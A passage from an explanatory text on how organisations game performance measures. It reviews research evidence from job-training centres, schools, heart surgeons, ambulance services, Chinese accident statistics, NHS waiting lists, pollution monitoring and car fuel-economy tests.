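The trial also could not show whether the awards made staff work harder. If extra effort had raised every trainee's earnings by $100, the comparisons between groups would have looked the same. Heckman and colleagues knew of only one source of evidence on this question in job placement. Burgess and colleagues found in 2004 that performance incentives at a British government agency raised productivity in small teams but not in large ones.

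### When centres reported trainees as finished

The official figures covered only people who had formally left the programme, and centres had some freedom to decide when that happened. Suppose the target is for 60% of leavers to have jobs, and 58 of a centre's 100 leavers do. The centre can reach the target by keeping four of the jobless trainees enrolled until the following year, since 58 out of 96 is just over 60%. A centre where 65 of 100 leavers have jobs can discharge eight more jobless trainees now and still meet the target, so that they don't lower next year's figure.

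According to *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects* (Koning and Heinrich, 2013), Courty and Marschke found in the JTPA records that centres tended to delay discharging unsuccessful trainees in bad years and to discharge more of them in good years, when the centres were confident of meeting the minimum standard.

Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, tested whether the manipulation only changed the reported figures or also took resources, such as staff time, away from useful work. They found that it reduced the benefit of training, which was the programme's true goal, as well as making the figures less accurate.

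The Department of Labor changed its measures several times, partly in response to such behaviour. In *Making Government Accountable*, Courty and Marschke describe a cycle in which officials introduced a measure, local managers learned to exploit it, and officials revised it, sometimes creating new ways to game it. Managers had the advantage because, unlike the officials, they worked with the programme every day.

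The randomised trial could not show whether the short-run measures were poor guides from the start or became poor guides after centres started earning money for them. To tell which, Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, estimate how closely a measure is related to the organisation's true goal before and after managers begin to be judged on it. If staff raise the measure in ways that do nothing for the goal, the relationship should weaken.

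Data from a public-sector organisation provided evidence that the relationship between a performance measure and the true goal weakened once the measure was rewarded. Testing for this weakening is valuable because it makes Goodhart's law falsifiable and doesn't require researchers to catch anyone gaming the measure. But the test needs a good independent estimate of the true goal, which most organisations lack. A weaker relationship could also have other causes, such as a change in the local job market or in the kind of people who apply.

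### Dutch and British welfare-to-work contracts

JTPA awards supplemented a centre's regular budget. In the Netherlands, by contrast, some private companies that helped unemployed and disabled people find work were paid nothing for clients they failed to place. Before 2003, the agency that ran Dutch unemployment and disability benefits typically paid about half the price of a contract as a fixed sum and the other half when a client found a job. It then moved some types of client to contracts with no fixed payment, and by 2005 these made up over half of new contracts.

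Koning and Heinrich used records on about 244,000 clients from 2002 to 2005. They compared the change in results for client types that moved to the new contracts with the change for types that did not. Companies knew roughly what kind of clients they were bidding for, but not which individuals they would get. They could send some clients back, but doing so too often would hurt their chances of winning future contracts. The table shows the estimated effect of the new contracts in percentage points.

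| Outcome | Unemployed clients | Disabled clients |
|---|---|---|
| Sent back by the company | −0.1 | +1.4* |
| Did not start for other reasons | −0.1 | +5.5* |
| Found a job | +2.8* | +1.2 |
| Found a job lasting 6–12 months | +2.3* | +3.3* |
| Found a job lasting over 12 months | +0.5 | −2.1 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

For unemployed clients, the contracts did roughly what the government wanted. More people found work, and there was no sign that companies avoided difficult cases. But nearly all the extra jobs were short. The transfer ratio from all jobs to those lasting more than a year was just under 0.2, and the increase in longer jobs could have been due to chance.

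The results for disabled clients were worse. Companies sent more of them back, and many more failed to start for other reasons. Some of this second group may already have found jobs, but companies may also have discouraged others from taking part. Total placements did not clearly rise, because for every three extra short jobs there were about two fewer long ones, although the fall in long jobs was only marginally significant.

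Companies can also accept difficult clients and then do almost nothing for them, which researchers call parking. Koning and Heinrich could not see how much help each client received, so they looked instead at how long clients who found jobs took to find them. That time should fall if companies concentrate on the easiest clients. Under the new contracts, disabled clients who found jobs took just under a fifth less time to do so, and the higher placement rate could not fully explain the difference. Unemployed clients showed no such effect. The result is consistent with parking, but it could also mean that companies became better at helping some disabled people without neglecting the rest.

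Koning and Heinrich attribute the difference between the two groups to financial risk. Disabled clients cost more to help and were less likely to find work, so a company that received nothing for a failure had more reason to avoid them. Companies also sent back more clients on contracts for fewer than 50 people, where a few failures could wipe out the profit. Even so, they sent back only 1–3% of clients in any year. In 2007, the Dutch agency took over the clients with good job prospects and left the harder cases to private companies. Koning and Heinrich note that this was nearly the opposite of what they would recommend based on their results.

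In Britain, the authorities assigned clients to companies and did not let the companies send anyone back. This prevented selection at the start, but companies could still park difficult clients to avoid spending money on them. The Work Programme, which began in 2011, paid companies mainly for getting people into lasting work and offered more for groups that officials expected to be harder to place. Higher payments can make it worthwhile to help a group that companies would otherwise neglect. But when the payment is the same for everyone in a group, companies still gain more from helping the clients who are easier to place.

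## Borderline pupils, excluded pupils and high-risk patients

State schools usually have less freedom than job-training companies to choose whom they serve, but they can still choose which pupils get the most help. If officials judge a school by the share of pupils who pass a test, that choice depends on how close each pupil is to the pass mark.

Suppose the pass mark is 60, and three pupils have expected scores of 40, 58 and 80. Their actual scores vary by luck, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Extra lessons would raise any pupil's expected score by 4 points. For the middle pupil, the lessons increase the chance of passing from about 34% to 66%. The first pupil will almost certainly fail and the third will almost certainly pass, with or without the lessons. All three would learn equally, but only teaching the middle pupil would noticeably improve the school's expected pass rate.

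If the pass mark were 42, the school would do best to help the weakest pupil instead. If officials judged the school by its average score, it would have no reason to prefer any of the three.

### Who gained in Chicago

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, looked for this pattern in Chicago after the city's 1996 promotion and probation policy and after the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which from 2002 judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a proficiency standard. To study the Act, they compared fifth-graders tested in 2002 with fifth-graders tested in 2001 who had done equally well in third grade.

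Pupils in the middle of the ability range gained in reading and maths after both changes, but those at the bottom did not. Under the federal law, roughly the weakest fifth showed little or no gain. Results for the strongest pupils were mixed. The standards were stricter in some grades and years than in others, and the pattern of gains suggests that teachers shifted attention towards pupils near whichever standard applied.

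The evidence on the 1996 policy is less consistent. Jacob found that weak pupils gained slightly more in maths and reading than stronger pupils in similar schools. The weakest pupils' lack of progress in Neal and Schanzenbach's study also does not prove that they learned less than they would have under the old rules.

### Taking pupils out of the count

A school can also raise its pass rate by excluding weak pupils from the calculation. In Chicago, a school where 14 out of 100 pupils reached the national reading norm could escape probation by excluding seven who did not, since 14 out of 93 is just over the required 15%.

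Special education, which provides extra teaching for children with disabilities, offered one way to do this, because many of these children's scores did not count. Jacob estimates that by 1998 the policy had increased the share of pupils in special education by 1 to 3 percentage points (14 to 24%), depending on the grade. The increase was concentrated in the weakest schools. Among sixth-graders in the bottom quarter nationally, placements rose by 50% in the weakest schools and about 32% in middling ones, but did not rise in the best.

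Schools also made more children repeat a year before they reached the grades with a promotion test. Between 1993–95 and 1997, the share of pupils repeating first grade rose by a third, and the share repeating second grade doubled. This gave children another year to prepare, but it also delayed when their scores would count.

Schools had considerable discretion over special education placement. *Causes and Consequences of Special Education Placement* (Cohen, 2007) cites a Colorado study in which only 43% of pupils receiving help for learning disabilities met the state's own criteria. Cohen found that placements in Chicago grew fastest in schools close to the probation cut-off, not in those far below it. Jacob's group of weakest schools included both kinds. Among 13-year-olds, the increase in placements was nearly 5 percentage points larger in schools with the strongest incentive than in those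 with the weakest. For the lowest-scoring tenth of readers, the difference was 11 points.

This apparent gaming may have helped the pupils. The weakest readers in schools with the strongest incentive became about 4 percentage points less likely to drop out of high school than similar pupils elsewhere; the average dropout rate was 46%. They also missed about two fewer days per semester, from an average of 14. The dropout result is statistically significant in only about half of Cohen's estimates, and there was no clear effect on grades.

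Special education can make it easier to graduate, so dropouts might have fallen even if pupils learned no more. This explains the fall in absences less convincingly. Schools under pressure might also have helped weak pupils in other ways, but that should have raised their Iowa test scores, and Cohen found that those scores fell. Some schools that reclassified struggling pupils to protect their own figures may therefore have given them support they needed anyway.

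### Two thresholds in Texas

Texas offers a better test of whether such pressure helps or harms pupils in the long run. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed nearly 890,000 pupils who started high school there between 1995 and 1999. The state rated high schools mainly by the share of tenth-graders who passed exams in reading, writing and maths. Each school's rating depended on its lowest pass rate in any subject for any sufficiently large ethnic or low-income group, and this was nearly always in maths.

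A school needed a pass rate of at least 25% in 1995 to avoid the rating "Low-Performing", and the requirement rose by five points a year to 50% in 2000. A school rated "Low-Performing" faced an evaluation that could lead to dismissals or closure. The higher rating of "Recognized" required 70% at first and 80% from 1998. It brought prestige and sometimes a small cash bonus.

Because the requirements kept rising, a school could be safe one year and at risk the next. Deming and colleagues used pupils' backgrounds and eighth-grade scores to predict which ratings each school might receive. They compared year groups that faced different amounts of pressure in the same school. The table shows the effects on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam.

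| Outcome | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School within reach of "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time | +4.7 points | −0.4 points* |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Annual earnings at age 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

*Not statistically significant.

Only about 10% of pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam attended a four-year college, so a change of nearly two percentage points is large. Their earnings at 25 averaged $14,000, so the gain in earnings was about 2% and the loss about 5%. For schools trying to avoid the bottom rating, dividing the increase in college attendance by the increase in maths passes gives a transfer ratio of about 0.4. The earnings gain is unusually good evidence that pressure to raise test results can produce lasting benefits, because a school cannot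 easily manipulate what its former pupils earn years later.

Stronger pupils' college attendance and earnings did not change reliably at either threshold. In schools at risk of the bottom rating, they became 0.7 percentage points less likely to pass tenth-grade maths on time, which could mean that teachers had moved their attention to weaker classmates. But this fall did not appear in a second set of estimates, which also used differences between year groups in the same school. In those estimates, stronger pupils became more likely to attend college. The harm to weak pupils in schools seeking the higher rating appeared in both sets.

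Deming and colleagues attribute the contrast to what each kind of school had to do to reach its threshold. Schools at risk of the bottom rating had an average of 212 pupils in a year group, and only 56% had passed eighth-grade maths, so over 90 had failed, too many to exclude. These schools added staff, particularly for remedial classes, and their pupils took more maths courses. Schools close to the higher rating had 114 pupils in a year group and an 84% pass rate, so fewer than 20 had failed, and excluding a handful could change the result.

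Texas did not count special-education pupils' scores towards a school's rating. In schools within reach of a "Recognized" rating, weak pupils became 2.4 percentage points more likely to enter special education between eighth and tenth grade, which more than doubled the usual rate of about 2%. They also took fewer maths courses. Texas let special-education pupils graduate without passing the tenth-grade exams, so schools had less reason to prepare them for those.

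Reclassification probably does not explain all the harm. If it did, about three-quarters of the extra pupils in special education would otherwise have gone to a four-year college, which is hard to believe when only a tenth of weak pupils went to one. Deming and colleagues report that the harm disappears when they control for special-education status, but the schools may also have neglected weak pupils they did not reclassify.

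The Texas results need not contradict Cohen's. In Chicago, pupils entered special education in elementary school, where those with learning disabilities typically received three or four hours of extra help a week. In Texas, pupils were reclassified in high school, which exempted them from an exam they would otherwise have had to pass. Excluding pupils from the count can therefore help or harm them, depending on what they receive instead.

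The same tests and the same kind of pass rate helped weak pupils near one threshold and harmed them near the other. The threshold's position mattered because it determined which schools were under pressure and how many pupils they needed to improve or exclude. A high threshold would not necessarily be harmful in a large school with many weak pupils, or under rules that counted everyone.

*When Does Accountability Work?* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016), an account of the study for general readers, adds that the gains and losses for weak pupils roughly cancelled out across the state. The loss per pupil was larger than the gain, but the losses occurred in high-scoring schools, which had fewer weak pupils. The study compares schools under different amounts of pressure within one system, so it cannot show whether Texas pupils would have been better off without the system.

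### Death rates for heart surgeons

Surgeons can also keep difficult cases out of their results by declining to operate. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, which redirects blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added individual surgeons' rates in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons, like job-training caseworkers, could notice details that the adjustment missed.

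Early studies of New York found that deaths after bypass surgery fell sharply, and attributed the fall to better care. But in a 1996 survey by Schneider and Epstein, 63% of heart surgeons said the published figures had led them to accept only healthier patients for bypass. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for the severely ill. Other surveys suggested that the figures had little effect on doctors' decisions.

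Studying only patients who had surgery cannot settle this, because turning away the sickest would lower the death rate even if nobody's care improved. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) studied elderly Americans admitted to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals have little control over which heart attack patients arrive, because these are emergencies. The study compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. It judged how ill patients had been by their hospital stays and costs in the previous year.

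After publication began, bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5% less ill on these measures relative to bypass patients elsewhere. Heart attack patients in general did not become healthier. Their chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, but the entire increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients did not receive more bypasses, and they received fewer angioplasties, an alternative procedure that reopens the artery from inside.

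Sicker patients' health suffered. The share readmitted with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points compared with the change for healthier patients, from a base of 9.4%, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. Deaths among sicker patients rose by 0.8 points in one set of estimates, but by less in the other, where the increase was not statistically significant. Healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. The harm to sicker patients also appeared when Dranove and colleagues used only the neighbouring states of Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey for comparison.

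The fall in operations alone can hardly explain these results. The share of sicker patients who had an angioplasty fell by about 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points, so each missed procedure would need to have caused more than one readmission. Hospitals also became slower to carry out procedures and diagnostic tests, which may have caused some of the harm. Dranove and colleagues suggest that other changes in care, which they could not observe, also contributed.

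When they looked only at bypass patients, as the early New York studies had, they also found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. They attribute this to surgeons choosing healthier patients. But deaths fell by about as much among bypass patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Either surgeons were selecting patients on details missing from the records, or better care explains some of the fall.

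Both could have happened at once. Heart attack patients accounted for only about a quarter of bypass operations on elderly people in 1994, so care could have improved for many of the others while sicker heart attack patients did worse. Publication also seems to have sent more severe cases to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) notes that patients and surgeons choose each other at the same time, which makes the two kinds of choice hard to separate. It reports that later work by Chen and Meinecke found both selection by surgeons and better care when results were public.

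Dranove and colleagues conclude that the published figures did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data cover at most the first four years, when most of the surgeons were the same as before. Over a longer period, publication might have driven out the worst surgeons or encouraged hospitals to invest in better care.

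## Changing the record instead of the performance

Someone who alters the record can improve a figure without changing the work at all, unlike a surgeon who has fewer deaths to report because they turn away the sickest patients. The job-training centres that kept jobless trainees enrolled until the next year did something similar to altering the record, since their success rates rose although no more trainees had found jobs.

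Unlike effort substitution, altering the record raises reported performance without improving the measured work. It also biases estimates of effort substitution. Suppose an ambulance service reports a rise of 15 percentage points in the share of urgent calls it reached on time, but only 10 of those points are real, and the share of other calls it reached on time fell by 5 points. The true transfer ratio is −5/10, or −0.5, but a researcher using the reported figures would get −5/15, or about −0.33. If a fraction s of the reported gain is false, the calculated ratio is (1 − s) times the true one, so both harm and carry-over look smaller than they are. If the whole gain is false, the incentive may appear to have produced a large improvement without harming other work.

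Where there is no independent check of the same output, researchers look for patterns that honest records would be unlikely to contain.

### Ambulances and emergency departments

From 1996, English ambulance trusts were supposed to reach 75% of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some managed only 40%. The target then became part of trusts' star ratings, and by the end of 2002–03 even the worst trust reported nearly 70%, according to Bevan and Hood. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had the same target but no star ratings, and missed it by large margins, according to Bevan and Hamblin's *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (2009).

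Ambulances travel different distances through different traffic, so the number of responses should fall fairly smoothly as response time increases. In some English ambulance trusts, it instead spiked at eight minutes. Government inspectors found evidence that a third of trusts had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. Bevan and Hood think the spike strongly implies that staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes.

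Crews might also have driven faster when they were about to miss the target, but they could hardly have timed their arrivals precisely enough to produce such a narrow spike. Changing a few records could make a big difference to a trust's rating. A trust that reached 72 of every 100 calls in time needed to change only three records per 100 calls to meet the target. But the inspectors reported how many trusts made corrections, not how many calls they corrected, so their finding does not show how much of the national improvement was false.

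Trusts could also influence the figures through their definitions. They disagreed about when the clock started, and the share of emergency calls they put in category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases classed as category A. There were also strong allegations that some trusts had moved depots from the countryside to towns. Such a move would be effort substitution, because it would speed up responses in towns and slow them elsewhere. It would leave no spike because the recorded times would be accurate.

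In 2004–05, hospitals reported dealing with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but the figure in the patient survey was 77%. False records may also explain part of this gap. But some patients may have counted time in an ambulance outside, and many hospitals were using recording systems older than the target.

The times in hospital records also peaked at four hours, though much less sharply than ambulance times did at eight minutes. At least in later years, much of that peak probably reflected real departure times, since Gruber and colleagues found that the target reduced deaths, which falsifying records could not have done.

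### Changed answers in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt developed a way to detect teachers or school administrators who had changed pupils' answers on Chicago's Iowa test. They used answers from 1993 to 2000 to look for classes with two unusual features.

One sign that a teacher had filled in pupils' answers was a large jump in scores followed by a poor result the next year. Pupils who have really learned more should keep most of the gain, but these pupils will fall back if nobody tampers with the next test.

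The other was an odd pattern of answers. Many pupils in a class might give identical answers to several questions in a row, or get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Suppose, for example, that each of 20 pupils has a 50% chance of answering each of five hard questions correctly. Each pupil then has about a 3% chance of getting all five right. If 12 of the 20 do so, someone may have filled in the same block of answers on several sheets.

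A good teacher can produce a large jump in scores without cheating, and pupils who have practised the same topic may give the same answers. But there is little reason for the two features to occur together in honest classes. Jacob and Levitt found that odd answers were much more common in the classes with the most suspicious changes in scores. From this excess, they estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. The true figure could be higher, because the method would miss a teacher who changed only a few answers or gave pupils extra time.

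In 2002, Chicago used Jacob and Levitt's method to choose classes for a retest under outside supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes suspected of cheating but held up in classes that had made large gains without odd answers. This is strong evidence that the method could distinguish cheating from good teaching.

Cheating on this scale is too rare to explain much of the rise in Chicago's scores. If it had raised scores by one standard deviation in 5% of classes, the city's average would have risen by only 0.05 standard deviations, compared with the gain of about 0.30 that Jacob estimated in maths. Even 0.05 overstates how much cheating contributed to the rise, because some teachers were already cheating before the policy.

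### Death ceilings in China

In 2004, China's central government began giving each province annual ceilings for deaths in several categories of accident. Officials were less likely to be promoted if their province exceeded a ceiling. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2017) compared each province's reported deaths with its ceilings. In every category, many provinces reported totals just below the ceiling and few reported totals just above it.

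Chance would not produce this pattern. Suppose a province's ceiling and true average are both 400 deaths a year. If the deaths occur independently, the annual total will typically vary by about 20, so the province has about a 19% chance of finishing between 391 and 400 and almost the same chance of finishing between 401 and 410. If nearly all such provinces report totals in the lower range, some have probably left out deaths or moved them to another category or year.

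Officials might have prevented some deaths by closing dangerous mines or policing the roads more strictly as the death toll approached the ceiling. That could keep more provinces under their ceilings, but officials cannot control accidents well enough to stop at 399 deaths instead of 402. The sharpness of the drop at the ceiling is therefore better evidence of false reporting than the fact that most provinces met their ceilings.

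Fisman and Wang also found larger falls in reported accidental deaths in provinces that gave city officials similar incentives. They suggest that incentives at different levels of government reinforce each other. The larger falls could mean that roads and workplaces became safer, or that more officials had a reason to under-report. Chicago could settle a similar question by retesting pupils, but an equivalent check in China would require an independent count of deaths.

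### Removals from English waiting lists

Records can be wrong without anyone having falsified them. When auditors spot-checked 41 English hospital trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors at 19 but deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at only three, according to Bevan and Hood. In 2025–26, politicians and researchers disagreed about a large number of patients who had left the waiting list without a recorded reason.

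The list counts pathways for planned hospital care, each running from referral to the start of treatment. One patient can be on several pathways. The long-standing target is for 92% of pathways on the list to have lasted no more than 18 weeks, and the interim target for March 2026 was 65%.

Hospitals report how many pathways begin and end each month. NHS England adds the new pathways to the previous list, subtracts the completed ones, and compares the result with the list hospitals report. It calls the difference "unreported removals". The table shows the calculation for March 2026, using monthly flows from NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data March 2026* (2026) and list sizes from Sky News' *Wes Streeting claims he hit his NHS targets*.

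| March 2026 | Pathways |
|---|---|
| List at the end of February | 7.22 million |
| New pathways | +1.95 million |
| Completed pathways | −1.71 million |
| Expected list at the end of March | 7.46 million |
| Reported list at the end of March | 7.11 million |
| Unreported removals | 0.35 million |

Hospitals completed about 240,000 fewer pathways than they started, yet the waiting list fell by about 110,000. Unreported removals made up 17.1% of all removals that month, the highest share since February 2024.

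Some of these patients had been treated. If a hospital finds in March that it treated someone in January, it takes the patient off the list but cannot add the treatment to March's completed pathways. Other unreported removals are duplicates or patients who missed their first appointment. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, also point to a booking system that automatically drops some referrals after 180 days without action, although they could not tell how many of those referrals had been on the official list.

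Hospitals also remove patients from waiting lists through validation, which means checking whether they still need to be there. Ministers' answers about payments for this work appear in *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), an annex to a letter from the shadow health secretary, Stuart Andrew, to the statistics regulator. Hospitals received £33 for each additional "clock stop", the formal end of a wait, above an agreed baseline. Validation payments came to £32.5 million in 2025–26, but the health department says it has no central count of the pathways hospitals removed through validation.

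The payment gives hospitals an incentive to remove patients too readily. HSJ reported concerns in January 2025 that the plan could be "wide open to gaming". Under official guidance, a clinician must agree before a hospital sends a patient back to the referring doctor, and hospitals should write to patients they remove. There are no published figures on how often hospitals follow this guidance.

Much of the dispute is about what to compare the removals with. Watson and Fisher, writing for the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, found that reported care alone could not explain the shrinking list. In May 2025, hospitals completed 86 pathways for every 100 new ones, and between April 2023 and March 2025 there were about 245,000 unreported removals a month. The removals were not necessarily improper, and the list would also have been longer without the extra treatment.

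In *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour*, Sky News compared unreported removals under Labour with those under the previous government. It counted 4.6 million in Labour's first 18 months, up from 4.3 million in the 18 months before. Without this increase, Sky News calculated, the list would have fallen by 110,000 instead of 330,000. It also attributed 17% of the list's change from growth to decline to unreported removals and the rest to more clinical activity. The 17% doesn't fit the other figures well, because the list had previously grown by just over 400,000, which makes the 220,000 difference closer to 30% of the total swing.

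*The Times* reported that removals had produced the fall in November 2025. The health department responded that reported activity accounted for 85.6% of removals that month, compared with 80–81% before the pandemic (Healthcare Management, *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists*). NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* gives a smaller difference, with unreported removals averaging 17% of the total before the pandemic and 14% since 2021.

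The government is right about the year as a whole. In *NHS: Waiting Lists*, a written answer to Parliament, health minister Karin Smyth (2026) puts unreported removals at 3.18 million out of 21.8 million in 2025–26, or 14.6%. That is about 265,000 a month, compared with 281,000 before the pandemic. The waiting-list analysts at Gooroo also found that unreported removals were not particularly high in November.

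If unreported removals had made up their usual 14% of the total in March 2026, there would have been about 73,000 fewer of them, and the waiting list would have fallen by about 37,000 instead of 110,000. This supports the experts in HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'*, who attributed most of March's improvement to the spike.

The NHS may have met its interim target only because of the extra removals. The target was for 65% of pathways on the list to be within 18 weeks, and the actual share was 65.3%. If all 73,000 of the extra pathways removed had already lasted longer than 18 weeks, keeping them on the list would have lowered the share to about 64.6%. If they were typical of the list, removing them did not change the share.

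The list was back up to 7.3 million by the end of June, according to NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data June 2026* (2026). But the share of the list within 18 weeks had risen slightly to 65.8%, so the improvement on that measure lasted beyond March.

Even for the full year, the government's comparison does not show that hospitals are validating less than before the pandemic. A validated removal counts as a completed pathway if the hospital records it in time, and NHS England says its payments support prompt recording. The payments could therefore lower the share of unreported removals even if hospitals remove as many people through validation as they did before the pandemic, or more.

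A completed pathway does not necessarily mean that the patient was treated either. It can end because a doctor decides not to treat the patient, or because the patient declines treatment or dies. In the year to June 2026, completed pathways per working day rose by 2.8%, but those that ended with a hospital admission for treatment fell by 2.4%. Outpatient treatment may have replaced some admissions, but the pathways that ended without an admission also include people who received no treatment.

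NHS England has a valid reason on record for 113,000 unreported removals in 2025. Of these, 49% ended because treatment had started, almost the same as the 50% for completed pathways. Another 23% followed a decision not to treat, and 11% followed a missed first appointment. But these records are only about 4% of a year's unreported removals, and the hospitals that recorded a reason may not be typical.

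NHS England also linked the removals to hospital records and found that at least 73% involved some outpatient or inpatient care. If the same share applied to the 2025–26 total, up to 860,000 pathways would have no such care on record. Many of these may have been duplicates, and the analysis left out scans and some other tests. A recorded appointment does not mean the patient received the treatment they needed.

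The published data cannot show how many people hospitals removed from the list while they still needed treatment. In July 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) wrote that the statistics do not clearly separate treated patients from those removed without treatment, or identify patients who return. A new referral normally starts a new clock, so someone who has already waited a year could reappear as a new patient.

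NHS England's *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics*, a page on its plans for the figures, promised a "deep dive" in summer and autumn 2026 into the reasons for unreported removals. There was no sign of published findings by early December. Better codes for those reasons would help, but they would still come from the hospitals whose performance is in question. It would be more convincing if someone outside the hospitals contacted a random sample of removed patients and asked whether they had been treated or still needed treatment.

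## Performing well only when and where the measurement is taken

Even an outsider's check can mislead if the people being checked know when it is coming. If a restaurant cleans its kitchen only on the morning of an inspection, the inspector's report will be accurate about that morning but not about the rest of the year.

Suppose a factory can run a smoke filter for $100 a day. The regulator measures its smoke on one day in six and fines it $1,000 if the smoke is dirty. If the factory knows the dates, it will run the filter only on those days. A larger fine would make no difference, because the factory would never pay it. If the factory cannot predict the dates, each day without the filter carries a one-in-six chance of a fine, or $167 on average, so running the filter every day is cheaper.

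Surprise checks do not guarantee good behaviour. If the fine were $500, the average penalty would be only $83 a day, too little to make the factory ever run the filter. Checks on known dates would then produce clean smoke one day in six instead of never. But their results would make the smoke look clean all the time, whereas surprise checks would show how dirty it usually is.

Manufacturers can exploit known test conditions in the same way, much as teachers can exploit predictable exam topics.

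### Air pollution on unmonitored days

American law limits the concentration of fine particles in outdoor air. Most monitoring sites measure these particles by drawing air through a filter, which staff then take to a laboratory. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites sample the air only one day in six and publishes the sampling dates before the year begins. A county that breaks the limits can lose approval for highway projects, and its factories face stricter rules.

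Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days between 2001 and 2013 around 1,193 sites that were monitored one day in six. The satellite passed over at about 10:30 every morning, and its data gave an estimate of the particles in each 10-kilometre square, based on how much they dimmed the sunlight. Because the six-day cycle moves through the days of the week, weekend traffic cannot explain a difference between monitored and unmonitored days.

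Particle levels were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. A gap of that size would make the monitors understate the average for all days by about 1.3%.

The gap was much larger, at over 7%, when a county's fine-particle level had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre in the previous month. The limit for the long-run average was also 15, so a county that kept up a 7% gap could have a true average of 15.5 but a recorded one of about 14.6, and appear to comply. There was no gap when recent pollution was far below the limit.

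The best evidence that the schedule caused the gap comes from 490 monitoring sites that closed. Before they closed, pollution around them was 2.1% higher on unmonitored days, and afterwards the difference disappeared. Zou also found no gap around more than 800 hazardous-pollutant monitors, which mostly followed the same calendar but had no legal limits to enforce.

Zou also found no detectable gap at sites that measured particles every day, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of 1.6%. The estimate for sites that measured every third day is more precise, and it is under 0.3% and not statistically significant. Doubling the frequency of monitoring might therefore prevent much of the gaming, but perhaps not all of it, because Zou found a gap at every-third-day sites that were far from any daily monitor.

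When a monitoring site closed, pollution rose by about 2.3% on the days that had been monitored, which were one in six. It rose by about 0.6% on the other days, which could be chance. So people seem to have been holding pollution down on monitored days, not moving it to other days. Nearby residents got slightly cleaner air on monitored days, with no sign of dirtier air the rest of the time.

A single factory has little influence over a county's readings and usually doesn't know how close the county is to the limit. Local governments do know, and when they expect bad air, many issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. But that is only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings studied, too few to explain most of the gap. The increase is better evidence that some officials were paying attention to the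 monitoring schedule.

Industry may also have contributed to the gaps. Counties with large gaps were more likely to have many wood-product manufacturers, which typically run at about 60% of capacity and can move work from one day to another. Coal power plants often run around the clock and cannot do this cheaply.

Some local governments may also have switched off air quality monitors when they expected bad air. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether shutdowns coincided with the governments' own pollution alerts. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters whose shutdowns did so in 14 metropolitan areas.

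### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

European carmakers knew exactly how officials would measure their cars' fuel use. A professional driver drove the car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations. The carmakers funded the test centres, and the rules did not expressly forbid them to modify the test car, so they could tape over its seams, remove the side mirrors and over-inflate the tyres.

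Low test results became much more valuable to carmakers after 2007, when the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each company's new cars. The limit was 130 grams per kilometre, adjusted for weight, and it took full effect in 2015. A company whose cars emitted 146 grams, the average in 2007, would have owed about €1,280 for each car it sold. Several countries also began to base car taxes on the official figures.

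Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared those figures with fuel consumption on the road. They used records of 24 million petrol station visits by about 266,000 Dutch drivers, mostly in company cars. The drivers paid with a card that recorded how much fuel they bought, and they entered their mileage each time.

Cars released up to 2006 used 12% to 20% more fuel on the road than their official ratings. For cars released in 2014, the difference was almost 55%, so a car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres would use about 6.2 litres. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the official improvement since the policy began was false. The transfer ratio from the laboratory to the road was therefore about 0.35, so cars did become more efficient, but by much less than their ratings improved.

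Some gap is normal, since real journeys involve traffic, cold weather and air conditioning. The evidence of gaming is that the gap grew so much after 2007, and for every major brand. The limit applied to all carmakers at once, so Reynaert and Sallee had no unaffected group for comparison and had to rule out other explanations one by one. One was that cars of different ages might use different amounts of fuel. Allowing for this reduced the estimated rise in the gap by 2014 from 41 percentage points to 34.

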